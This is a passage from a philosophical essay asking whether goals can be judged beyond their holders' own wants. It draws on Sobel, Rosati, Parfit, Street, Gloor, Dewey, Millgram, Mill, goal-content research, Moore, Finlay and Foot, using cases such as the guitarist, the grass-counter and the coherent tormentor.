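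Sobel replies that information can correct a person's picture of what she wants. The woman who longs to marry her sweetheart is responding to a happy marriage she has imagined rather than to the one she would get. With better information, she would respond to the actual marriage, and Sobel thinks we can say this without assuming that the marriage is good or bad independently of what she wants. He compares it to finding out someone's favourite ice cream. We let her rinse her mouth between flavours so that she tastes each one as it is, but we don't need to know beforehand which flavour she should prefer.

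This is a good answer to the objection about the watch. The ice-cream example may be a little too easy, though, because the taster presumably already wanted a flavour she would enjoy, and the test only shows her which one that is. A person who learns facts that give her a new final end may have no earlier want that the new end serves better. Sobel would point out that she needn't find the new end alien. Parents tell children to try a food because they might like it, and travellers ask local people where to eat, although neither the children nor the travellers want the particular dish yet.

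### One adviser and many lives

Even if it makes sense to ask what a fully informed adviser would want, such an adviser may be impossible. Some of what she needs to know comes only with experience, as Paul argued about parenthood, and Sobel pointed out in 1994 that some experiences interfere with others. His example is a first kiss. To compare all the first kisses a person might have had, the adviser would have to know what each was like. But after the first few, she could no longer experience a kiss the way someone who has never kissed anyone would.

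She could instead forget each life before she starts the next, and get all her memories back at the end. But she may then remember judging the same lives differently. Suppose that during a life devoted to the guitar she rated that life 9 and a life devoted to chess 5, and that during the chess life she rated chess 9 and the guitar 5. Each life averages 7. To prefer one, she would have to trust one set of memories more than the other, and she has learned no reason to do so. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's more general worry that the limits these theories remove are part of what makes us able to value things as we do.

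Rosati (1995) made a related objection, which Norlin (1995) summarises. Some choices change what kind of person one is, such as the choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity to them. To appreciate either life fully, one must already be a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so completely from one to the other that she would have no settled personality on which to base a preference.

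Rosati also doubted that people have any reason to listen to such an adviser. To understand how a tactless woman's remarks hurt her friends, the adviser must be able to feel for them, and may then want her to be gentler. But if the woman lacks empathy, the adviser's wish may mean no more to her than a chocolate-lover's advice means to someone who hates chocolate.

The same problem arises with the man who enjoys cruelty. If his adviser comes to understand the victims by sharing their distress, the adviser will probably want him to stop, but only because the adviser has acquired a sympathy the man lacks. If the adviser understands the victims' pain and enjoys it as the man does, the adviser will tell him to go on. The adviser knows the same facts about the victims in both cases, so the advice differs because of the adviser's character.

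Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He suggests asking what a person would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing. *Against utilitarianism*, an online outline of Sobel's argument, objects that Sobel demands an adviser who never makes a mistake, a standard no way of judging lives could meet. A reader adds that a theory doesn't have to rank every pair of lives. We use the word "bald" without being able to say whether it applies to every head, and two very different lives may not be comparable.

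Rosati doubts the adviser's authority because full-information theories start from a person's current motives, which may conflict with her ideal of who she should be. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals are among her motives, so the adviser can take them into account. The theories still have defenders, including Fumagalli (2025) in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*.

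The more modest versions seem good enough for ordinary decisions. The guitarist only needs to know a fair amount about two or three possible lives, and an adviser who sometimes couldn't rank them would still be worth consulting. But a modest adviser is no more likely than a perfect one to object to a man who understands cruelty and likes it.

### The man who doesn't care about Tuesdays

Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, imagined a man whose wants seem irrational although he makes no mistake about the facts. The man cares about his future pains and pleasures as most people do, except for any on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation on Tuesday over a slightly painful one on Wednesday. He doesn't believe that Tuesday's pain will hurt less, or that it will happen to someone else.

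Street defended this man, and *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, a 2009 reply, describes her two ways of imagining him. In one, his wants change at midnight. On Monday he arranges to have the operation the next day, but on Tuesday he is horrified and tries to cancel it. Someone could exploit this to take his money. He pays £1 on Monday to move the operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, then £1 early on Tuesday to move it back, so he has lost £2 and the operation is still on Wednesday. His problem is at least partly that his earlier and later selves want conflicting things.

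In Street's other version, he doesn't mind Tuesday's pain even while he feels it. She suggests that he might then be calm, like a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals, and hardly suffer. If so, his choice looks sensible. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday because pain had stopped bothering him.

The reply argues that this makes the man too easy to defend, because he now avoids suffering like everyone else and just doesn't suffer on Tuesdays. To test real indifference to suffering on Tuesdays, we should imagine that pain feels the same to him every day. Suppose he can choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, and a machine will make him believe on Tuesday that it is Wednesday, so his usual calm won't protect him. If he chooses Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays, and if he chooses Tuesday,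 he no longer looks sensible.

The man who chooses Tuesday passes all the tests that depend on his own wants. His preferences don't go in a circle, they can fit with everything else he cares about, and he knows exactly what he will go through. Someone who relies only on those tests has to accept his choice or say that he is so unlike any real person that we shouldn't trust our reaction to him. The second reply has some force, since most of us have never met anyone with a settled attitude to a day of the week. But it is hard to believe that his choice would be reasonable if he were real.

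### The coherent Caligula

The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined someone much worse, a perfectly coherent Caligula, named after the Roman emperor. He wants to make other people suffer as much as possible, and has no false beliefs or conflicting wants. Street accepts that this man would have reason to torment people. According to Walden, she holds that what a person has reason to do depends on the values he happens to start with. On this view, if he doesn't care about the suffering of others, and can remain indifferent coherently and with full awareness, there is no ground for saying he has a reason to relieve it.

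On Street's view, everyone else still has strong reasons to stop the bully, because they care about his victims and their own safety. Her view also implies that most real bullies are making a mistake by their own standards, because they love somebody, want people to trust them, or would be ashamed to see a recording of what they did. But it also implies that a bully who got rid of those feelings would lose his reasons to stop bullying, and most people would say that he had become worse.

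In a passage quoted in *Moral Lottery* (2011), Street compares people who insist that Caligula is missing a truth to someone who insists, with no independent evidence, that he has won the New York Lottery. There are countless coherent sets of values a person could have, including those of Caligula, the grass-counter and a man devoted to clasping his hands. If only one set is correct, she thinks, we should assume that ours probably isn't. *Moral Lottery* objects that a lottery has a known number of tickets, each with the same chance of winning, and that it isn't obvious that we can treat possible sets of values that way.

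Smith (1989) suggests how reason itself might rule Caligula out. Most philosophers agree that a person is irrational if he thinks he should reach an end, knows the means, and has no desire to take them. Smith describes a second principle that might be just as binding, which is that if you can relieve someone's pain, doing so is desirable, other things being equal. If this principle is valid, Caligula reasons badly in much the same way as a man who ignores the means to his ends. Smith doesn't claim to have proved it, and he grants that sceptics may be right to doubt it. Even if he could prove it, he would be judging Caligula by a principle that applies regardless of what Caligula wants.

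### Life goals

Lukas Gloor, a writer on ethics who rejects the idea that values exist independently of what anyone wants, has worked out how to judge goals by their holders' own standards. His central concept is a life goal, which is something a person pursues for its own sake and has organised herself to pursue well. She looks for better ways to reach it, cares about it in every part of her life, and tries not to lose it.

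Most of what people pursue doesn't meet this definition. Gloor calls these pursuits life plans. A doctor who cares deeply about saving lives at the hospital, but never asks how she could save more of them elsewhere, has a life plan. It probably also meets her needs for respect and interesting work. The guitarist may have one too. Life goals also grow out of needs, but the person comes to identify with the goal more than with the needs behind it. This resembles Allport's account of motives that persist after their original causes are gone.

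Gloor thinks people choose life goals much as they decide what to do at the weekend. Someone who can't decide whether to go skiing imagines both weekends and keeps redescribing them. Staying at home is "cosy" and then "lazy", and the slopes are "cold" and then "a chance to toughen up". She decides when one choice feels like her own, whether or not she believes it will make her happiest. Similarly, a person might take up an altruistic life goal knowing it will be a burden, because she is satisfied now with the decision to live that way.

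Gloor thinks people can still go wrong, because some life goals rest on false beliefs or bad arguments. He describes a woman with agoraphobia whose life goal is to spend happy moments close to her house, and suspects that she is coping with her fear rather than pursuing what she really wants. He leans towards respecting people's life goals, but has doubts when someone hasn't considered the alternatives and couldn't explain why others object, especially if the goal makes her miserable. He also thinks that even thoughtful people may find no single right answer. One person may plan everything around living as long as possible while another prefers to enjoy the next few decades, without either being mistaken.

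The weak point is that if a person can keep changing the description until she feels comfortable, her comfort shows little about whether she has chosen well. Elster's fox was comfortable once he had redescribed the grapes as sour. Gloor admits that the ability to redescribe helps people to rationalise as well as to stand by their values. Talking to people who chose differently might help her notice when she is rationalising.

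Gloor's framework handles the guitarist and the grass-counter fairly well. If either still holds the goal after thinking honestly about the alternatives, nobody else is entitled to overrule it. By the same test, a man who still wanted a life of cruelty after honest thought, and could explain why others object, would have made no mistake. Gloor has grounds to discourage him, since people with extreme goals are hard to live and cooperate with. But those are reasons for other people to obstruct him, based on what they want, and he could accept them all without seeing any reason to change.

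## Can a goal be tested by pursuing it?

Gloor's skier chooses between two weekends by imagining them. Dewey would have said that imagination could only narrow the choice, and that she would have to ski to find out whether skiing was worth the trouble. He thought the same about much larger goals. In his view, someone who judges a goal worth pursuing is predicting that she will value what happens when she pursues it. This prediction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sums up as "try it, you'll like it", can turn out to be false.

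The guitarist can test her belief that it would be good to play well. She is predicting, among other things, that in a year she will still want to pick the instrument up and won't much regret the evenings she spent on it. If she practises for a year and comes to dread it, the prediction has failed, however good her arguments for learning music were. Dewey thought arguments can only make such a judgement plausible enough to try.

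A failed trial doesn't show what went wrong. If playing the guitar hasn't cured someone's restlessness, she may have had a poor teacher, or she may have misunderstood her problem and been lonely rather than short of things to do. Dewey compares rethinking the problem to a doctor reconsidering the diagnosis when the treatment doesn't work.

### Prizing and appraising

Dewey distinguishes two things that people call valuing. People prize something when they like it or hold it dear, which they can do without thinking. They appraise it when they ask whether it deserves to be prized, given what it takes to get it and what it leads to.

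Suppose a woman loves ice cream but can't digest lactose. At first she just eats ice cream. Then she notices that it gives her a stomach ache each time, and works out why. She could give up ice cream, take pills, or switch to a lactose-free kind. The pills would be a nuisance and the lactose-free kind tastes just as good, so she switches. She began by prizing ice cream. After appraising it, she wants something slightly different and knows why.

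Dewey therefore held that someone's desire for a thing "only raises the question of its desirability; it does not settle it". Eames (1961), in *The Cognitive and the Noncognitive in Dewey's Theory of Valuation*, quotes this line but complains that Dewey never explained how prizing turns into appraising. Dewey sometimes describes enjoyment as passing into judgement unnoticed and sometimes as needing a shock to do so. If prizing involves no thought, it is hard to see how a later judgement could be faithful to it. If the two differ only in degree, every judgement of value may be just another liking. Dewey eventually said that prizing and appraising were phases of one development. That seems right about the ice cream, since the woman still likes it, but her liking now depends partly on what she has learned.

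### The walker and the ditch

Another example shows how a goal can change before anyone reaches it. A woman is walking to a lake when she comes to a deep ditch. She decides she can't jump across and looks for something to use as a bridge. The only log long enough is narrow at one end, and she has poor balance and could hurt herself badly if she fell. There is also a hungry-looking bear on the other side. By now she no longer wants to go to the lake.

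Dewey thinks she was working out her goal while she looked for a means, whereas the usual picture treats her goal as fixed. When she set out, she had only a rough idea of what going to the lake would involve. As she examined the ditch, she learned that her goal was actually to reach the lake by way of a narrow log and a bear, and she decided against it.

A critic could say that she merely added up things she already cared about, such as swimming and not breaking a leg. Dewey answers with the example of a man buying a suit, who usually cares more about durability than style. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sturdy suit scores 8 for durability and 3 for style, and a smart one scores 4 and 8. If he gives durability twice the weight of style, the sturdy suit wins by 19 to 16. But he needs this suit for job interviews. If he now gives style twice the weight of durability, the smart suit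 wins by 20 to 14. Dewey thinks that people often settle such weights only when they see the actual choice, because the old weights came from a different situation.

### Does this judge only means?

The man changes his weights because he wants the job, and the walker turns back because she wants to avoid injury, but neither has tested those wants. The standard objection to Dewey is that his account lets us judge things only as means to something else, so the judging either never stops or stops at wants that people simply have, as Hume said.

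Dewey admits that judgement always stops for the moment at what he calls "the brute act of holding something dear". But it needn't always stop at the same place. The walker takes her safety for granted at the ditch. If she later notices that she has turned back from every walk this year, she can ask whether she is too cautious, while taking something else for granted.

Dewey also thinks it makes no sense to judge an end without considering what it takes to reach it and what results from reaching it. In his view, people settle means and ends together, so they can't finish judging one before starting on the other.

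Philosophers who criticise this reply say that it doesn't remove the difference between instrumental and intrinsic value. A patient may decide that saving a tooth isn't worth the drilling, but if she goes ahead, she wants the drilling only for the sake of the tooth. The relation between means and ends also runs in one direction. The walker wants the log because she wants to reach the lake, not the other way round. People seldom value a means as highly as its end. Some means become part of the end, as playing scales becomes part of playing well, but others don't, such as the scaffolding that a builder takes down.

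The critics also accuse Dewey of confusing a goal with the plan for reaching it. *Means and Ends* (Dewey, 1938), a reply to an essay on morals by the Russian revolutionary Leon Trotsky, distinguishes the actual outcome from the end-in-view, the idea of the outcome that guides the work. A builder's idea of a house is a means, because it directs the building. Dewey objected to the maxim that the end justifies the means because people let the end they professed justify what they did, instead of looking at what their actions would actually bring about.

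This is a good warning, but it doesn't answer the critics. The builder's idea is a means to the house, but not vice versa. Dewey is right that people shouldn't decide to pursue an end without knowing what they would have to give up for it and what would result. But when the walker turns back, she learns only that the lake isn't worth a broken leg, not whether a swim is worth having for its own sake.

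### Pleasure as evidence

Perhaps someone could learn that swimming is worth wanting by swimming. Millgram (1993), in *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning*, argues that enjoying something can be evidence that it is worth wanting, much as seeing something is evidence that it is there.

His example is Michelle, who works for a company that looks after plants in offices. When she found a tree that had lost nearly all its leaves, she tried to revive it to save the cost of a replacement. She pruned it, watered it carefully and gave it rooting hormone, and it recovered. This thrilled Michelle, who discovered that she liked bringing living things back to health and wanted her next job to involve it. She had started with a purely instrumental reason and came away with a new final end and a reason for having it.

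Millgram compares testing a goal by pursuing it to looking for milk. If he believes there is milk in the refrigerator, he expects to see a carton when he opens the door. When he sees it, he believes it is there without inferring this from his other beliefs. He may be mistaken, but reasoning about what is in the refrigerator has to start from beliefs like this one. Similarly, someone who wants a thing expects to find it desirable when she gets it. Millgram thinks pleasure just is finding a present experience desirable. By pleasure he means something more like the feeling that work is going well and that one wants to continue than a particular sensation.

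Displeasure can be evidence too. Pat waited tables in New York while she tried to become a dancer. She began each job with enthusiasm, came to hate it, fought with the boss and lost the job, each time sooner than the last. She was crying constantly before she understood why. She walked out of her final job on the first day, before taking an order. She says she took her misery as a sign that she was doing the wrong thing, and wasn't just looking for a way to stop it.

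A hedonist, who thinks pleasure is the only thing people want for its own sake, will say that Michelle wanted pleasure all along and found that trees supplied it. Millgram replies that pleasure is evidence that something is worth having, and that the hedonist mistakes this evidence for the goal. Similarly, people who investigate something usually end up with firmer convictions, but they want the truth. Someone who wanted only convictions could get them from smooth salesmen, but he would stop believing the salesmen once he noticed why he believed them. Millgram thinks that a pleasure also feels hollow once people realise that it doesn't indicate anything worth having. That may be true of flattery, but plenty of people know that slot machines are a waste of time and still enjoy them.

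People also agree about milk far more than they agree about what is enjoyable. Millgram answers that different things are desirable for different people, so two people with opposite tastes can both be right. He explains boredom similarly, arguing that the twentieth cup of milk gives less pleasure than the first because it really is less desirable.

On this account, the grass-counter's enjoyment is evidence that counting grass is good for him. But if every difference in taste can reflect a real difference in what is desirable, it is hard to tell when a pleasure is misleading. Millgram accepts that some pleasures are, and mentions the drug addict's. We know that the addict's pleasure misleads him because we can see what the drug does to the rest of his life. Dewey wanted people to examine wider consequences of this kind.

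### Mill's breakdown

Enjoying one tree or one swim tests a small goal, but testing a whole way of living takes years. In *On Liberty* (1859), the British philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that people should be free to try "experiments of living" as long as they don't injure others. In a 1991 article, the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that Mill's own early life was such an experiment.

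Mill's father educated him on the principles of Jeremy Bentham, who held that pleasure is the only good and that one pleasure is better than another only if there is more of it. By his mid-teens Mill had made reforming society his goal in life. In 1826, when he was 20, he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted came about at once. He realised that he wouldn't, and fell into a depression that lasted for months. It began to lift when a scene in a French writer's memoirs moved him to tears. Later he found lasting help in Wordsworth's poetry.

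Anderson reads this as evidence against Bentham's theory. Under that theory, a man trained to take pleasure in the general happiness should have been happy working for it. The theory also couldn't explain why poetry helped Mill when other amusements didn't. He came to believe that some pleasures are better in kind than others, that people need to cultivate their feelings as well as their powers of analysis, and that they are most likely to find happiness while aiming at something else. These beliefs could explain both his breakdown and his recovery.

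For Anderson, a view of what is good fails when someone lives by it and her life goes badly in ways that the view can't explain or put right. Her report that she did or didn't enjoy herself isn't enough to show this. Mill's case is still weak evidence, because it concerns one man, who described it many years later. Overwork and a domineering father might have made him depressed whatever his philosophy. He also remained a reformer all his life, so the experiment changed his view of happiness more than his goal.

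### What surveys of goals have found

Psychologists have followed larger groups. In *Goal striving, need satisfaction, and longitudinal well-being*, Sheldon and Elliot (1999) asked whether it matters how well a goal fits a person's developing interests and core values, a fit they call self-concordance. Researchers usually measure it by asking people why they pursue each goal. Enjoyment and real belief in the goal raise the score, while pressure from others and fear of feeling guilty lower it. The World Database of Happiness entry *Sheldon & Elliot (1999)* describes a sample of 169 American students followed for three months. The database also lists a second sample of 73.

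Students whose goals fitted them better kept up their efforts more, and so were more likely to succeed. Success also did more for their well-being. Sheldon and Elliot say this is because reaching such goals meets psychological needs. Sezer, Riddell and colleagues (2024) tested a broader version of the model and concluded that it could usefully include more factors.

A larger body of research compares the content of goals. In 1993 Tim Kasser and Richard Ryan argued that people who put wealth ahead of personal growth and close relationships tend to be worse off. They later grouped wealth with fame and good looks as "extrinsic" aims. The "intrinsic" aims on their questionnaire are growth, relationships, helping the community and health. Calling an aim "intrinsic" here doesn't imply that it has intrinsic value in the philosophers' sense. In *Further examining the American dream* (1996), Kasser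 and Ryan found that adults who gave extrinsic aims more relative importance had less vitality and more physical symptoms.

Bradshaw, Conigrave and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Side of the American Dream*, combined 105 studies of 70,110 people. They report correlations, which run from −1 to 1:

| What the score measured | Correlation with well-being | Correlation with ill-being |
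|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic aims | 0.24 | −0.11 |
| Extrinsic aims, simple average | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Extrinsic aims compared with all of a person's aims | −0.22 | 0.23 |

A correlation of 0.24 is ordinary for psychology, but it accounts for only about 6 per cent of the differences in well-being between people.

The last two rows differ because of the scoring. Suppose someone rates wealth, fame and image at 5, 6 and 7, and the four intrinsic aims at 4, 3, 4 and 3. Her extrinsic average is 6 and her average over all seven aims is about 4.57, so her relative score is 1.43. That score would rise if she came to care more about money, but it would also rise if she came to care less about her friends. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Intrinsic and extrinsic aims correlate with each other at 0.24. If both vary equally from person to person, the simple scores alone imply that the gap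 between a person's extrinsic and intrinsic averages correlates with well-being at

(0.07 − 0.24) / √(2 − 2 × 0.24) ≈ −0.14

So well over half of the −0.22 could appear even if wanting money did no harm, because people with high relative scores care less about the things that go with well-being. Bradshaw and colleagues claim only that putting extrinsic aims first is bad, not that the aims are bad in themselves. They say this holds universally, but the figure of 0.23 for ill-being comes from just seven studies, six of them in North America, with 966 people in total.

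Most of this research also can't show what causes what, since unhappy people may turn to money for comfort. Bradshaw and colleagues describe a two-year study of students that comes closer to Dewey's test. Students with extrinsic goals were as likely to achieve them as students with intrinsic goals, but only those who achieved intrinsic goals gained in well-being. The Center for Self-Determination Theory's *Goals Values and Aspirations* adds that achieving extrinsic goals was linked to more symptoms of ill-being. If the students who achieved extrinsic goals expected success to make them happier, they were wrong on average.

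All of these studies measure how well people feel and function, not whether their goals are morally good. In the meta-analysis, wanting to help the community correlates with well-being at 0.18 and wanting personal growth at 0.25, but this does not show that helping others is the worse goal. A man who enjoys cruelty and believes in it might also score very high on self-concordance.

### When a trial is a poor test

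A trial can change the person who judges it. After a year of practice the guitarist has a better ear and several friends who play, and both affect what she thinks of the year. Dewey wouldn't necessarily object, because he expected people's tastes to change as they tried things. He trusted a connoisseur's liking more than a beginner's because the connoisseur has noticed more about the thing and its effects. But if the guitarist would have grown fond of anything she practised for a year, her fondness is no reason to prefer the guitar to the accordion. To check for this, she should talk to people who gave up after a year as well as those who stayed.

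People can try some goals only once. By the time a parent knows how raising a first child went, it is too late to choose differently. As Paul argued, imagining parenthood beforehand doesn't help much either. Dewey would have such a person consult history and the social sciences, which record the results of other people's trials. Those records help with parenthood, which billions of people have tried, but much less with a way of life that is new. Even someone who can repeat a trial never sees the results of the trials she didn't make, and Dewey accepted that she may always be missing something better.

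Pursuing a goal to test it may also harm other people. A father who wants to find out whether very strict discipline makes for a happy family experiments on his children. If he judges the results only by whether he values them, he may count his children's silence at dinner as a success. Mill's rule against injuring others would forbid some of these experiments, but the rule limits which trials people may make and isn't itself the result of any trial.

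### The tormentor enjoys his results

Suppose the man who wants to make others suffer predicts that he will enjoy humiliating his junior colleagues. He tries it and enjoys it. He has weighed the risk to his job, he sleeps well, and a year later he likes it even more. His judgement that the goal was worth pursuing seems to have passed the test.

The philosopher Herbert Marcuse, a refugee from Nazi Germany, saw the same problem on a much larger scale. Dewey had written in *Theory of valuation* that desires are reasonable when people form them after considering the actual conditions and resources. In his review of the book, Marcuse replied that the desires behind fascism could be "frightfully reasonable" by that measure. Dewey expected people to revise their values once they learned that those values had served a small group's privileges and held everyone else back. Marcuse thought this too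 hopeful, because many people outside the ruling group had enjoyed the cruelty and were glad not to have to think for themselves. Those who resisted fascism couldn't confirm their values by experiment without first defeating it.

Dewey has an answer to the tormentor. He wanted people to judge their goals by the consequences for everyone, and the tormentor has looked only at the consequences for himself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dewey also thought there were three sources of evidence that nobody could reduce to one. The tormentor has consulted what he wants after reflection, but not the claims that other people make on him or the approval or disapproval of those who observe him.

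Dewey would also look at what the man is becoming, since each humiliation strengthens his taste for the next. Dewey could likewise condemn someone who laughs at the victims of an earthquake, even though the laughter hurts nobody, because it feeds a trait that typically leads to cruelty. He thought that before endorsing a desire, we should ask whether we could approve of a person who had it. He held that the good is what good people desire, meaning people with foresight and wide sympathies. On this view, the tormentor's approval of his own results counts for little, because he lacks the sympathy to judge them well.

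Dewey would say that the demand for wide sympathies comes from experience, like everything else in ethics. Anyone can observe that victims complain and that onlookers are disgusted. He treated even the rule that everyone's interests count as a hypothesis that people can test by living according to it. He accepted that some complaints are unreasonable and some disapproval is prejudice, but thought people could test those too.

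But someone has to decide whether the test has succeeded. If the tormentor decides by his own satisfaction, he could try sympathy for a year, find it a burden and drop it. If everyone's satisfaction counts, sympathy will probably do well, but then the victims' suffering already counted before the trial began. The trial can show the tormentor that cruelty hurts them, but not that their pain should matter to him. Marcuse made much the same point about freedom, which he said Dewey preferred "prior to all test and verification".

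So Dewey brings in a standard from outside the tormentor's own wants, though not from outside human life, since it rests on what his victims and other people want. Dewey could reply that science has the same problem, because no experiment proves that anyone should care about the truth. The comparison is helpful, but people who ignore the truth about ditches and bears tend to suffer for it, whereas the tormentor can ignore his victims' pain and still enjoy the rest of his life.

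## Is there a standard that depends on no one's goals?

Even if we know that the tormentor enjoys humiliating his colleagues, is glad that he enjoys it, and would still want to do it however long he thought about it, we can ask whether his goal is good. The British philosopher G. E. Moore built an argument on questions like this in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his 1903 book *Principia Ethica*. He concluded that being good can't be the same as being wanted, being enjoyed, or having any other natural property.

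### The open question

Moore takes a proposed definition of "good" and asks whether a thing that fits it is good. One definition he considers is "what we desire to desire", which is close to what Lewis later meant by a value. The guitarist desires to play well and desires to have that desire, so by this definition playing well is good. Moore would then ask whether it is good that she desires to desire it, and she could wonder about that too. But if the definition were correct, she would only be wondering whether she desires to desire to desire to desire to play well, and nobody has anything so complicated in mind. Similarly, someone who asks whether pleasure is good isn't asking whether pleasure is pleasant.

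Moore objects to philosophers who find something that all good things share and think they have defined goodness. He doesn't deny that pleasure is good, but he thinks "good" doesn't mean "pleasure", just as "yellow" doesn't mean "orange" although an orange is yellow. If one philosopher defines good as pleasure and another as what people desire, they can't argue about ethics. The second can prove that people desire things other than pleasure, but the first can accept this as psychology and keep his definition. If they are only reporting how most people use "good", they give nobody a reason to do anything. Moore concluded that "good", like "yellow", stands for something simple that has no definition.

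Moore's argument is about meaning, but two expressions with different meanings can refer to the same thing. People knew what "water" meant long before chemists discovered that it is H₂O, and someone who has never studied chemistry can still sensibly ask whether water is H₂O. Goodness might likewise be a natural property that nobody could identify just by thinking about the word. People can also doubt a correct definition, because they can use a word well without being able to define it. Coffey (2014), in *In Defense of an End-Relational Account of Goodness*, is among those who think Moore failed to show that "good" has no definition.

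The argument also doesn't prove that there is a property of goodness, or show which goals have it if there is. But Moore's question is a useful check, much like Hume's complaint about "is" and "ought". Someone who says that the tormentor's goal is natural, or that it satisfies him, still needs to argue that it is good.

### Good for what?

Moore may have been looking for the wrong kind of thing. People call parking spaces, newspapers and routes to work good, and we can ask what each is good for. A space by the exit is good for a driver who wants to leave quickly and bad for one who wants shade. In *Confusion of Tongues* (2014), the philosopher Stephen Finlay argues that "good" is always relative to an end in this way. The Philosophers' Magazine's review of the book gives the meaning of "good" as roughly "with such properties as conduce to conversationally salient ends", which means that a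 good thing makes some end the speakers have in mind more likely.

Suppose the guitarist has a 10 per cent chance of being able to accompany her sister by next summer if she practises alone, and a 40 per cent chance if she takes lessons. Lessons are then good relative to the goal of accompanying her sister, but bad relative to the goal of saving money.

"Good" may describe a relation to an end even when nobody mentions the end. Coffey, who defends his own version of this theory, points out that "is in front of me" needs only one noun to make a sentence, just as "is brown" does, but it describes a relation to the speaker. If "good" works the same way, "a good goal" is incomplete until someone names an end, as "ten miles away" is incomplete until someone says from where. Playing the guitar is good for seeing more of one's sister and bad for keeping a building quiet. Counting grass is good for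 getting out of the house. Tormenting people is good for making them afraid and bad for their sleep.

This theory can explain why Moore's question stays open. Someone who hears that a thing is pleasant and asks whether it is good may be thinking of an end other than pleasure.

But the theory leaves no room for intrinsic goodness, which Coffey considers its most troubling apparent fault. He answers that people can deliberate well without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related objection, that when people use "good" in ethics, they often don't seem to mean good relative to anything. For example, someone who calls the tormentor's goal bad doesn't expect him to reply that it is good for his own ends.

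Finlay thinks that even here the speaker has an end in mind, and that ordinary habits of conversation explain why she leaves it out. A cook who says "You ought to add salt" doesn't say "if you want the soup to taste good". Someone who tells the tormentor flatly that his goal is bad leaves out the end of sparing people pain, and so speaks as if that end weren't open to discussion. This puts pressure on him to share it. *Oughts and Ends* (Finlay, 2021) extends the theory to the "ought" in moral demands.

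Laskowski, in *How to Pull a Metaphysical Rabbit out of an End-Relational Semantic Hat*, objects that even if Finlay is right about the word "good", goodness may not be a natural property, because that depends on how the conversation supplies the missing end. In moral talk, that end may be whatever is really worth achieving, and then Moore could ask his question again.

Finlay's theory is a plausible account of how people use the word "good". But under it, the tormentor's goal is good relative to some ends and bad relative to others, and the theory doesn't determine which of those ends should count.

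### Reasons that come from the facts

Parfit thought that some aims are worth achieving because of facts about the aims themselves, whether or not anyone wants to achieve them. In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit (2001) uses "reason" to mean a fact that counts in favour of a belief, a desire or an act. Someone who wrongly believes that his hotel is on fire may be rational to jump into the canal, but he has no reason to jump.

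Desire-based theories hold that all our reasons for acting come from what we want now, or from what we would be motivated to do if we knew the facts and thought them through. Parfit defends a value-based theory, which holds that our reasons come from whatever makes an aim worth achieving. Most of what people want is worth achieving in some way, so both theories usually give us some reason to pursue it. But people often prefer what is less worth achieving, so the theories often disagree about what we have most reason to do. Parfit also accepts that wanting something can change the facts that give us reasons. If the grass-counter will enjoy an afternoon of counting and be miserable without it, he has a reason to count, but that reason comes from the enjoyment or the misery rather than from the want itself.

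The theories disagree most about reasons for having aims in the first place. Parfit thinks a desire-based theory can't explain why anyone should want a thing for its own sake. He argues against such theories from agony:

1. Everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony.
2. A person might have no wish now to avoid it, even after thinking clearly about all the facts.
3. On a desire-based theory, that person would have no reason to avoid it.
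4. So desire-based theories are false.

Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, accepts the first premise but denies that desire-based theories conflict with it. Parfit says that a sensation is agony only if the person who has it intensely dislikes it. Sobel thinks this dislike may well be a kind of desire, and an especially trustworthy kind, because someone in agony knows exactly what the sensation is like. If future dislikes can give people reasons now, a desire-based theorist can say that everyone has a reason to avoid future agony. Parfit objects that desires can be about the future, whereas people can dislike only what they are feeling at the time. Sobel answers that this distinguishes dislikes from only some desires.

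Sobel seems to have the stronger argument here. But even if Parfit were right, he would have shown only that the tormentor has a reason to avoid his own agony. As Sobel notes, people accept that more readily than they accept that everyone has a reason to be moral. Parfit thinks a reason to care about other people's agony follows easily, because what makes agony bad is what it is like for the person in it, whoever that is. The tormentor may reply that his victims' agony gives them a reason but gives him none. Parfit can only tell him that he is overlooking a reason, and Street would ask how anyone came to be able to detect such reasons. A value-based theorist can answer that everyone who argues relies on some judgement of this kind, even if it is only the judgement that evidence is a reason for belief.

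This approach gives the clearest support to people who think the guitarist has a better goal than the grass-counter. She can point to what she hears in the music, the skill it takes, and the pleasure it gives her sister, while he can point to very little besides his own enjoyment. But Parfit's theory has no scale for weighing these facts, so two people who accept it could disagree about how much the music adds.

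### The life of the species

The British philosopher Philippa Foot looked for a standard in the kind of creature that has the goal. She begins *Natural Goodness* (2001) with plants and animals. An oak with shallow roots has a defect, because oaks need deep roots to stay upright. So does a wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt, because wolves live by hunting together. These judgements don't depend on what anyone likes. Foot thinks we can judge human choices in the same way. People can't live well unless they can rely on one another, so a man who cares nothing for promises or for other people's pain has a defective will.

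Paolini Paoletti (2023), in *The good and the powers*, defends one such view, on which a good member of a kind fulfils the goals essential to that kind, or is disposed to. ("Goals" here include ones the organism doesn't represent.) Living according to reason might make Socrates a better human being, but getting a big house wouldn't, even if he wanted one. Studying philosophy would then be good for him only because it helps him live according to reason.

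One objection is that nature also fits us for bad things. People in many times and places have bullied and plundered, and some left more descendants because of it. Paolini Paoletti lists several versions of the problem and thinks his theory can solve them. A missile that works well kills and destroys. A demon whose essential goals were evil would be morally better off if something stopped him from reaching them. Fulfilling one's essential goals seems good only if those goals are already good.

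Foot could reply that she is asking what human beings need in order to live well, not what is common or what leaves the most descendants. A person can live well without having children. This answers the objection about the plunderers' descendants, but Foot still has to say what living well includes. If the tormentor asks why it includes trust and not domination, she can't answer by describing how people live, because they live in both ways. He may also ask why he should mind being a defective human being if he enjoys it, since the lazy wolf still eats.

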